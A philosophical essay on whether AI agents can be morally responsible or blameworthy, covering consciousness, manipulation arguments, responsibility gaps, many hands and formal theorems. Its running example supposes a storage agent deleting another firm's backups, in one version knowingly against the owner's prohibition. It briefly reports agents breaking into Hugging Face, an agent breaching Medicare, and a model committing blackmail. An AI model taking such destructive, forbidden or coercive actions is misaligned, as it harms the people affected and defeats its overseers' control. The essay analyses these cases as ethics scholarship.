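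Semler illustrates responsiveness to reasons by imagining Aleks choosing between two ways home, the shorter of which would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against that route, and take the longer one because of it. Feelings help people do this and can also mislead them, but Semler sees no step that would be impossible without them.

Her account of understanding draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These are all reasoning abilities, and an agent that learned from the deletion to respect another firm's computer reservation would show one of them.

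Semler then questions how much experience contributes to moral understanding. Mel has felt sad, but a friend with depression could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. We also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. The octopus example is weaker. Véliz could reply that we condemn making an octopus suffer because we assume its suffering is bad in something like the way ours is, and we know how bad ours is from having felt it.

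Semler concedes that her view is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt pain would help someone understand the rest of morality. Véliz answers that feeling makes us care. Semler thinks a desire could do this instead. A robot without feelings could want people to do well, and it might have fewer selfish desires, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Her reply requires that desires can exist without feelings. Altehenger and colleagues considered four theories of desire, and three of them would allow this.

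Semler argues more convincingly that a being without consciousness could *do wrong* than Véliz does that it could not. Véliz's examples show how people come to care about harm, but they do not show that there is no other way. Blame raises a further difficulty because it can be anything from a silent judgment to an angry rebuke. We can judge that an agent acted badly without asking anything of it, but when we rebuke wrongdoers we usually ask them to feel remorse, which a robot without feelings could not do. Semler accepts that some of our practices would be out of place with such a robot, for example praise meant to make it happy. She also expects that philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility will not be convinced.

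### The psychopath

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that machines lack moral agency only because they aren't clever enough yet. Psychopaths are conscious and often intelligent, and they can explain what other people consider wrong, but they show no real guilt or sympathy. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are.

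Véliz claims that moral agency requires sentience, not that sentience is enough for it, so psychopaths who can feel pain but lack moral agency would be consistent with her view. Moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary too, and a being needs sentience to have them. She cites research in which more callous psychopaths tended to tolerate more pain, and suggests that moral emotions may require a certain sensitivity to pain. The correlation fits her view, though it doesn't show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness.

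Semler doubts that psychopaths' lack of feeling determines whether they are moral agents. They may be moral agents who behave badly, or they may not be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves by reasons. She draws on a distinction between cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, sharing the feeling. Psychopaths tend to be good at the first and poor at the second. A language model can also describe how the owner of the lost backups is likely to feel, and there is no good evidence that it shares the feeling.

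Suppose a psychopath cheats a pensioner out of her savings and feels no guilt. If he deserves blame, his lack of guilt does not excuse him, and it should not excuse a machine either. Véliz could still insist that the psychopath has felt pain and the machine has not. If he does not deserve blame, consciousness is not enough, and we would have to find out whether a conscious AI agent also had moral emotions before we could tell whether it could be blameworthy.

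### Companies and artificial persons

People blame companies, which have no experiences of their own, and may go on blaming them after the managers responsible have retired. This is only limited evidence that blame does not require consciousness, because companies contain conscious people, as Semler notes. The same point weakened List's comparison between companies and machines. When a resident complains that a factory has poisoned her well, somebody at the company can be ashamed of it. So the example does not show that blame would still make sense if no part of the wrongdoer could feel anything.

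In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider systems that would have no consciousness. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that the only condition for counting as a full and equal member of society is having two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life.

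Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, but that both require persistence, because Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. A copy of a language model that ran for a few minutes might conceivably suffer, but it could hardly pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think today's AI agents have the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them by accident. Developers would probably have to build the powers in deliberately.

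This argument is about who has the standing of a person, not whom to blame, but the two are connected because the ability to act from principles of justice is a large part of what we assume about someone when we blame them. It would be odd to accept a machine as an equal member of society and also hold that it could never do wrong. A critic can reply by adding sentience to Rawls's condition, or by giving the condition up, as Lazar had briefly recommended in earlier work. The argument relies on Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that parts of the argument would fail on the account in *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls links the sense of justice to being liable to feel guilt.

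Mogensen reaches a related conclusion without relying on Rawls. In *Once More Without Feeling*, he argues that a being could be autonomous and deserve respect even if nothing could make its life go better or worse for it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems, rather than looking for the property that makes something a person. On this view, a society can give a machine only the useful parts of the bundle. It could make the machine culpable, for example, without deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent then does harm, there may be nobody else to hold to account. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can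 seize although nobody thinks ships are conscious.

This is a reasonable way to decide who should pay or what a court may seize. It is less convincing for blame. A village may settle a dangerous quarrel by blaming an innocent stranger for a fire, but the usefulness of the blame doesn't make him deserve it. Leibo and colleagues could answer that a practice of scapegoating does more harm than good in the long run. That is probably true, but it isn't the main reason the stranger has been wronged. Torrance (2014) compares the view that moral status depends on facts about a being with the view that it depends on how others relate to it. He thinks much of the disagreement can be removed but a considerable core will remain, and the stranger's case seems to belong to that core.

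### Beavers and ethical nihilism

Beavers ended his 2009 review of *Moral Machines* hopefully, as he thought that trying to make robots moral sheds "considerable light" on human morality. By 2011 he was worried about what it might reveal. In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, Beavers (2011) argues that machine ethics may lead people to give up much of what they have meant by morality.

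Beavers takes the history of the word "thinking" as his model. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* begins with Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers suggests that we came to speak this way partly by narrowing the idea of thinking to computation. His phone may be smart, but he does not consider it thoughtful, insightful or wise, and those words have little place in the scientific conception of thinking.

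He fears the same for morality. Engineers need a morality they can program, but Kant's ethics and utilitarianism are both hard to program, partly because a machine would have to work out which of countless facts bear on a decision. Engineers therefore turn to mixed methods and judge the results by behaviour. One proposal is a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if its moral performance could be mistaken for a person's. If passing is enough for moral agency, then conscience and moral feeling are only one way of producing good conduct, and a machine can do without them. Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents then disappears. With no inner life to consider, we could ask only which agent caused what, and moral responsibility would be reduced to causal responsibility.

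Véliz also rejects Moor's distinction, but for the opposite reason. She thinks nothing can really identify and respond to moral problems without being sentient, so every explicit ethical agent would have to be a full one. Beavers worries people will decide that full ethical agency never amounted to more than the explicit kind.

We can see why he finds this threatening. Someone who lies awake over a broken promise thinks her guilt is part of taking it seriously. If a machine could keep promises just as well without guilt, her guilt might begin to look like an inefficient biological mechanism. Some researchers already welcome machines of this kind. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, require only that machines behave in an ethically responsible way. They think ethical robots must recognise the feelings of others but should not have emotions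 themselves, because feelings often carry people away.

Beavers's argument depends on the assumption that morality is only a matter of producing the right behaviour. Without it, a machine that behaves well shows only that good conduct is possible without an inner life. A vending machine never steals a customer's change, but that doesn't show that honesty is unnecessary. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) rejects the assumption. He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, so building ethics into a machine misunderstands what ethics is. If a son must decide whether to put his father in a home, a program could tell him what most good sons would do, but it could not make the decision his own.

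Another answer is that machines would need something like guilt after all. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a mechanism for correcting errors. Criticism prompts guilt, which leads people to change how they see the situations in which they chose wrongly. Robots will make mistakes too, so they need an internal state with the same function, which the article calls "machine guilt". On this view, guilt and blame still have a function, but Beavers is partly right, because machine guilt might not feel like anything.

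Beavers may be right that a moral agent can do without guilt, but that would not make experience irrelevant to morality as long as agents can hurt those who have it. The loss he fears would be limited to the inner life of agents. Anderson and Anderson's robots must attend to human feelings, so their good conduct depends on somebody having feelings, even if the robots have none. Similarly, a promise-keeping machine still keeps its promises to someone.

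### If nobody can tell

If Himma is right, blame for machines depends on whether they are conscious, and there is no accepted way to find out. A proposed behavioural test, the ACT, looks at whether a machine independently develops ideas that depend on consciousness, such as ghosts or souls. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* points out that the result would persuade few people. Those who think consciousness requires a biological brain would not believe a machine that passed, and enthusiasts do not need convincing. Language models are a further problem for the test because they have learned to talk about souls from human writing.

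When we are unsure whether a machine is conscious, the cautious choice depends on what we are about to do to it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to avoid hurting something but a bad one for blame, since we do not condemn people on a small chance that they deserve it. We may therefore have to be careful with a machine because it might be able to suffer, and still withhold blame because it might not be a moral agent.

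It also matters how confident we are that blame requires consciousness at all. Suppose the owner of the backups thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent in version C is conscious, and a 50% chance that Semler is right that consciousness is unnecessary. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent's possible lack of consciousness does not rule out blame is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

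If new evidence raised the chance that the agent is conscious from 10% to 30%, the result would rise to 0.65. If a better argument instead raised the chance that Semler is right from 50% to 70%, the result would rise to 0.73. The figures are invented, but they show that someone with these doubts could learn more by working on the philosophical question than by testing the machine.

Even 0.55 is only an upper limit on the probability that the agent is blameworthy, because the agent would also have to meet the other conditions, such as responding to moral reasons. That probability is too low to justify resentment. But the owner does not need to know whether the agent feels anything to describe its action as a knowing violation, insist that the company withdraw the agent's access to the storage system, and ask the company for compensation.

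## Does responsibility pass from designers to machines as machines grow more complex?

When the owner of the lost backups asks the company for compensation, the company may reply that the agent itself chose to delete them. The developer may add that nobody could have predicted this choice. If the owner then blames the agent, a philosopher could object that it had only the aims people gave it. If all three replies are good, the owner has nobody left to blame.

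A complex machine might be responsible even though people designed it, and its complexity might make those people less responsible. Either claim could be true without the other, but people often combine them by imagining that responsibility passes from the designers to the machine once the machine is complex enough.

### Does its design excuse a machine?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even if engineers built a robot that had feelings, understood moral reasons, and could examine and change its own values, its history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. They had already set out the reasoning in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name an ability that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next model. Hakli and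 Mäkelä therefore grant the robot every ability and ask how it got its values.

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it acquired its values. In one of his examples, Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day because she has come to value it above everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now want the same things and work the same hours, but Mele thinks only Ann governs herself. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the robot, like Beth, does not govern itself.

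Beth differs from a new machine in an important way, though, because the brainwashers removed values she had formed herself, whereas a new machine has no earlier values to remove. The machine is closer to Ernie, the main character in Mele's zygote argument.

In one thought experiment, the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. The goddess Diana knows those laws and the exact state of the universe, and she wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Thirty years later Ernie thinks carefully, decides for his own reasons to act, and does exactly what Diana planned. Many people feel that he is not responsible.

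This is a manipulation argument, a type of argument that philosophers use against compatibilism. Compatibilists think people can act freely and responsibly even if the past and the laws of nature determine their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general form, which is roughly this:

1. If someone manipulates an agent into an action in this way, the agent is not responsible for it, even if she meets every condition that compatibilists set.
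2. An agent whose action follows from the past and the laws of nature does not differ from her in any relevant respect.
3. So that agent is not responsible either.

Hakli and Mäkelä need something like the first premise, but the second would be awkward for them. If ordinary people in a universe like Ernie's are no more responsible than he is, then a robot's history gives it no better excuse than those people have. To excuse robots while still holding people responsible, Hakli and Mäkelä have to find a relevant difference between being designed and being produced by other causes.

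Some philosophers doubt that a designer's plan affects whether the agent is responsible. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie with a specific plan for what he will do thirty years later. Fischer considers the plan irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible. Kearns also rejects the zygote argument, concluding in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) that it does not threaten compatibilism. Mickelson suggests instead that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. Nobody creates themselves, so this explanation would excuse everyone.

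This excuse faces a further difficulty in version C of the backup case, where the agent knowingly violates the owner's prohibition. Ernie and Beth do what their manipulators wanted, but nobody wanted the agent to override the prohibition. If Ernie is excused because Diana planned his action, the agent has a weaker excuse than he does.

### Training and upbringing

Parents, like engineers, install values, and they begin before the child can object. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's beliefs and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he has a crisis, gives up nearly all his old values, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could imagine a robot in this story. We can, because they have already granted that the robot can reflect on its values. They could reply that engineers also gave the robot this ability, but the son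 did not choose the genes and schooling that gave him his.

Training would have to differ from upbringing in some way that matters for responsibility, and one possible difference is how much control the makers have over the result. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his supposed free will in a way she would dislike. He takes her lack of worry as a sign that Ernie is not free. AI developers do worry about how their models will behave. OpenAI did not expect its agents to break into Hugging Face, and developers test new models because they do not know what the models will do. In this respect they are more like parents than like Diana. Their worry shows that they lack Diana's kind of control, but it doesn't show that a model is free, since people also worry about fireworks, which have no free will.

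Another difference is that children take part in their own upbringing. A ten-year-old argues about the rules at home, and by twenty some of her habits come from choices she made herself. A language model's answers also influence its training, but the model does not decide whether the resulting change is an improvement. The difference is smaller for a two-year-old, whose parents shape much of what she later builds on.

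The largest difference is that parents lose most of their power as the child grows up, while a developer can retrain a model at any time, and the company can change its storage agent's priorities by editing a sentence in the agent's instructions. This is much closer to what the dean did to Beth than to raising a child. Hakli and Mäkelä make the related point that a company's members keep control of its goals and actions. They concede that the comparison does not fully apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control.

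So a machine's history would sometimes excuse it, even if it was otherwise fit for blame. If the company had written "ignore what other owners say" into the instructions, the agent would have a good excuse for ignoring the prohibition. In version C the company gave it only a savings target. The target may excuse the agent for caring about savings, but it is a poor excuse for ignoring the prohibition, just as a salesman's quota does not excuse him for lying to customers.

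*Engineering responsibility* (2022) considers the view that our practices of holding one another responsible partly determine who counts as a responsible agent. If that view is right, and being designed does not rule out being responsible, a firm could create new responsible agents by building machines able to take a proper part in those practices. It would have an obvious motive to do so if each new agent relieved the firm of some of its own responsibility.

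### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines already relieve their makers of responsibility, without taking it on themselves. He called the result a responsibility gap: a machine does harm for which someone should be responsible, yet no one is. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
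2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer and operator gradually lose that knowledge and control.
3. The machine is not a fit bearer of responsibility itself.
4. So for some of its actions nobody is responsible.

AIBO, the robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999, is a simple example. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes how AIBO learns to respond to its owner's phrases and adapts its walk to the shape of the house. Suppose it learns to run down the hall and knocks over a child, though Sony did not program it to run there and its owner did not teach it to.

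The second step is weaker than it looks, because a maker can predict a type of accident without predicting the particular one. Sony could not have known that this dog would run down this hall on a particular afternoon, but it could have known that a toy that learns to move faster may knock somebody over, and it could have limited the toy's speed or weight. Unpredictability can also increase what we should expect of a maker. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that developers who cannot predict what a system will decide have to think even more carefully than other designers about what could go wrong.

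In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. This would be a war crime if a person did it, so Sparrow looked for someone to hold responsible and ruled out each candidate in turn.

Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers, at least if they had warned the army about the weapon's limitations, because an autonomous system may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose its targets, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Sparrow also rejected holding the machine responsible. In Hakli and Mäkelä's summary, his reason was that holding someone responsible requires that punishing or rewarding them at least makes sense, and robots cannot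 suffer.

Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause. But if deploying such a weapon is wrong, whoever deploys it is to blame for doing so. Sparrow could reply that blaming a commander for deploying the weapon is different from blaming him for these particular deaths. That is true, but the families of the dead could still blame the commander for deploying it.

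### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap mix up several problems. They distinguished four:

- In a culpability gap, a harm occurs and nobody is a fitting target for blame or punishment.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to those affected what they and the system did, and why.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get such an explanation from public officials or institutions.
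- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design and use a system are not aware of their duties towards others, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil them.

In the backup case, each of these gaps can arise without the others. If the company's engineers cannot say why the agent chose the other firm's folder, there is a moral accountability gap, even if the company was clearly at fault for giving the agent access. If the company were a city council and the files held residents' housing applications, there would also be a public accountability gap. If no employee had the job of checking what the agent could delete, an active responsibility gap existed before anyone lost a file.

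Only the culpability gap is about whom to blame, and it is the one that mainly concerns Matthias and Sparrow. It is also the hardest to close, because better records can help explain what happened but cannot make an innocent person guilty. The active gap is the most useful to find early, because the company can close it by assigning the responsibility to someone.

### People who knowingly take a risk

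Lauwaert and Oimann deny that autonomous machines necessarily create a culpability gap. They think Matthias and Sparrow ask for too much when they require people to control events after setting them in motion in order to be culpable. Their counterexample is a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel, and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew this might happen and decided to drive anyway, so they consider her responsible.

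They say the same about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or should know, that such machines sometimes kill civilians or hit cyclists.

Lauwaert and Oimann also compare the commander with an officer who arms a child soldier, and they expect most people to blame the officer when the child kills civilians. Sparrow had used child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion, since children are too independent for an officer to control fully and too young to be fully responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann's view is more convincing, because the difficulty of controlling a child does not excuse the officer who armed him.

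The epilepsy example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. The driver still had control when she picked up her keys, so the example moves the control condition to an earlier time instead of removing it. The size of the risk also matters. If her doctor had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, we would probably call the accident a misfortune. Every driver knows that brakes can fail, but we do not blame drivers for every accident that brake failure causes. Taking a foreseeable risk makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable.

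Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Such a gap is now less likely for AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company can hardly claim it never imagined an agent exceeding its permissions. A maker in 2004 could more plausibly have said it had no idea what kind of thing might happen.

An October 2026 opinion piece in The Guardian about an AI agent's breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, flatly denies that the machine was responsible. It points out that nobody blamed the computers when telephone outages at Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. It argues that in a case like the Medicare breach, either the person who entered the prompt or the corporation that produced the program made a mistake. This is usually a good guess, but still an assumption.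 The piece also says that nobody can inspect a large model and work out why it did what it did. If so, a model might take a harmful action that no one's mistake explains.

Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be bad. Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that a gap would be a moral disaster. A programmer can sometimes fix a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without naming a culprit.

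These replies work well for real accidents, but less well if someone calls a harm an accident too early, because people often discover that someone was at fault by looking for a culprit. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the whole problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. The epileptic driver's case fits their view because it raises the same difficulty with an ordinary car.

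### Many hands and the nearest human

Sometimes many people are to blame for a harm, but nobody can tell how much each of them contributed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, which is rare in large organisations.

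Lauwaert and Oimann use the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was hard to find out who was responsible for what.

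More people are involved when the machine is an AI agent. In version B, the mistake version, one engineer may have written the permission in a confusing way, another may have tested the agent only on private folders, and a manager may have approved its access without reading the request. The owner of the files doesn't know any of them. From outside, this can look like a responsibility gap, and each of the three has a reason to describe it as one.

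Conversely, one person can receive all the blame because she was closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. But here a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to do it without warning and with unreliable instruments.

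The company in the backup case could create a crumple zone by making an employee approve every deletion. If the agent sends her 500 requests in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each, even without a break. When she approves a deletion she should have refused, the record will show her name and the time. She may deserve some blame, but a fair judgment would also consider who gave her this job and whether anyone could have done it well.

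### Too much responsibility

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm, many people are responsible, and that the trouble comes from having so many rather than from a gap in responsibility.

Kiener understands responsibility as answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if others can properly ask her to explain and justify her part in it. He claims that someone is answerable whenever she caused or contributed to a harm of a kind she had a duty to guard against. He calls this answerability "strict" because she need not have been at fault.

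Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents may ask the driver what happened, and that he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not stop in time.

Suppose Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. The same may be true of testers, regulators and the designers of the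 car's warning display.

Kiener sees a dilemma, because we do not have the means to make all these people answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. But there are often good reasons to approach certain people first. Kiener himself suggests that it may be appropriate to start with those who contributed more. It would also be sensible to start with whoever has the best access to the records.

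His argument does more to close the moral accountability gap than the culpability gap. It shows that the owner of the backups can demand an explanation from the company and the developer even if neither was careless, but it does not show that either deserves blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. In version A, the fault version, a frank explanation of the coding error and a promise to fix it might well be enough. But if the developer had known about the error for a year, the owner would reasonably want to blame the developer as well.

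### What the formal results prove

A series of papers from 2025 analyzes responsibility gaps mathematically. Under their strict definition, a participant in a decision is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a way to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. A decision procedure has a gap if some outcome leaves nobody responsible, and it allows "diffusion" if some outcome leaves two or more participants responsible.

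A simplified version of the storage system shows how both arise. The agent acts first, followed by an employee who can see what the agent has done. The table covers only cases in which the owner loses its files.

| Rule | What happened | Who could have made sure that the files survived? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion needs both | Both choose deletion | The agent and the employee | Diffusion |
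| Either can delete | The agent deletes | Neither | Gap |
| Either can delete | The agent holds back and the employee deletes | The employee | One is responsible |
| Only the employee decides | The employee deletes | The employee | One is responsible |

In the second row, the agent could not guarantee that the files would survive, because the employee might still have deleted them if the agent had held back. By the time the employee's turn came, the files were gone.

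In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that such a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whatever happens, one participant will at some point be able to settle the outcome either way. The result covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. For example, if deletion needs both parties and the agent declines, nobody is responsible for the files' survival, because neither party could have ensured their deletion.

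*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers procedures in which participants take turns. Any such procedure that avoids diffusion of responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. If there are only two participants, one must be a dictator from the beginning, as the employee is in the last row of the table.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for a gap. In the second row, the agent could have held back. If the files had then disappeared, the employee would have been responsible, so the agent could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any loss. They call this responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility and define higher orders in the same way. They prove that when each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and the outcome is bad, someone is always responsible at some order no higher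 than the number of participants. However, Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) proves that checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

These theorems are valid, but they prove less about blame than the word "responsibility" suggests. In the second row, the agent deleted the files and the employee did nothing. Under the but-for test, the agent's command would be the cause, and few people would tell the owner that nobody was responsible just because the employee might have done the same thing. The definition also ignores what participants knew and whether they were capable of moral judgment. Naumov and Tao say that people use "responsibility gap" both for procedures like these and for cases where whoever acted is not a moral agent. If the agent alone could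 decide about every folder, the procedure would have no gap by their definition, but Matthias would still find one.

The theorems show that a company cannot get rid of both problems by adding more approvals. To ensure that exactly one party is responsible, it has to give that party decisive power at some point. The rule in the last row does this, but it also leaves the employee with 500 requests a day.

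The original backup case follows the rule in the first row, since the loss required both the company's grant of access and the agent's command. The company and the agent were therefore both responsible in the formal sense, and neither one's responsibility reduced the other's.

### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

The idea that responsibility passes from designers to machines depends on there being a fixed amount of it, so that more for the machine leaves less for its makers. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death and can't use the other as an excuse.

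The mistake probably comes partly from how compensation works. If the other firm lost £60,000, it should not collect the full amount from both the company and the developer. The piece in The Guardian proposes that when nobody can work out who was at fault, the user and the corporation should each be liable for the full amount and divide the cost between them, so whatever one pays reduces what the other owes. Blame is different, because the owner can resent the company for its carelessness without resenting the developer any less.

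*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes treating moral responsibility as a role distributed among human and artificial agents. We can divide up duties, as when a surgeon asks a nurse to count the instruments so that she need not count them herself. But the surgeon still has to choose someone who can count, and if she knowingly chooses someone who can't, she is also at fault when the nurse miscounts.

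In version C, suppose the company gave the agent access to the shared storage on Monday without reading the developer's warnings, and the agent deleted the files on Friday. A year later, philosophers and engineers establish beyond doubt that the agent was a moral agent and deserved blame. This discovery would change what we think about the deletion, but it would not make the company's conduct on Monday any less careless.

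Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. That is a reason to reject the machine's agency as an excuse for its creators, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is blameworthy too.

A machine's traits can indirectly affect how much blame its makers deserve. It is reasonable to rely on a colleague who has shown good judgment for years, and a hospital that hires a well-qualified surgeon with excellent references is not careless if she turns out to be a murderer. Similarly, if a company had strong evidence that its agent respected other people's property, it would deserve less blame for giving the agent access because its trust was reasonable, whether or not the agent deserved any blame.

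We therefore have to ask about the company and the agent separately, which gives four possible results:

| | The agent is not blameworthy | The agent is blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The company was careless | Blame the company | Blame both, each for its own wrong |
| The company took reasonable care | Blame neither of them | Blame the agent |

For responsibility to transfer completely, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, the company has to become careful and the agent has to acquire whatever makes a being blameworthy. These changes have different causes, and greater complexity guarantees neither. The company may even become more careless if it gives a more complex agent more power without finding out how the agent will use it. If the company does take reasonable care but the agent still isn't blameworthy, we end up at the bottom left, where neither is to blame. The developer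 may still be at fault, and if it isn't, the owner has suffered an accident.

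## What would blaming or punishing a machine achieve?

If the company took reasonable care and the agent isn't blameworthy, the owner of the lost backups has nobody who deserves her anger. Blaming the agent might still do some good. Parents tell off a toddler who bites his sister because it may teach him to stop, although they don't think he deserves it as an adult would. A man may also deserve a rebuke for cheating his brother thirty years ago, even if it would only restart the quarrel. So knowing whether a machine deserves blame isn't enough to tell us whether blaming it is useful.

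### What blame does

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that we have a reason to blame some machines even if no machine is ever blameworthy. They examine what blame does among people and how much of this it could still do when directed at a machine. They count many responses as blame, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online. The machines they have in mind meet List's conditions for intentional agency, as the storage agent plausibly does.

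People sometimes blame others for retribution, to make the guilty suffer because they deserve it. Altehenger and Menges set this function aside, partly because they do not think anyone's suffering is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could hurt a machine. Most people dislike being blamed, but present machines plausibly feel nothing, and there is little reason to assume that they want to avoid blame.

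Blame can also change behaviour, if its target can recognise it and use it as feedback. A machine could detect angry responses and alert a human supervisor, who would decide whether to adjust its priorities. Or it could learn from a database of past blame and adjust itself. Altehenger and Menges see technical difficulties but no obstacle in principle. They expect machines to have some advantages over people, because weakness of will won't stop a machine from acting on what it has learned, and a well-programmed one won't respond by blaming somebody else.

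This is too hopeful about current language models. Grok 3 Beta committed blackmail that it had described as unethical, which at least resembles weakness of will. A storage agent with fixed settings will learn nothing lasting from an angry message unless it keeps notes or somebody passes the message to its developer.

Blame also serves to start a conversation. If you tell a friend that her joke about you was cruel, she may explain herself or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubt that the machines of their time could take part in such a conversation, because not even designers could say why a system had reached one decision instead of another. But discussing what American slaveholders did still helps the living to recognise similar wrongs, even though the slaveholders cannot reply. Pedestrians could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly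 ahead of other people's safety.

The pedestrians could also protest to put on record that the car's priorities are unacceptable. This protest is largely for the protesters and those who hear them, so the car need not understand it. Blame also signals the blamer's values to bystanders. When someone objects angrily to a colleague's racist joke, the victim learns that she has an ally. A customer could send the same signal by objecting if a robot waiter served white people first.

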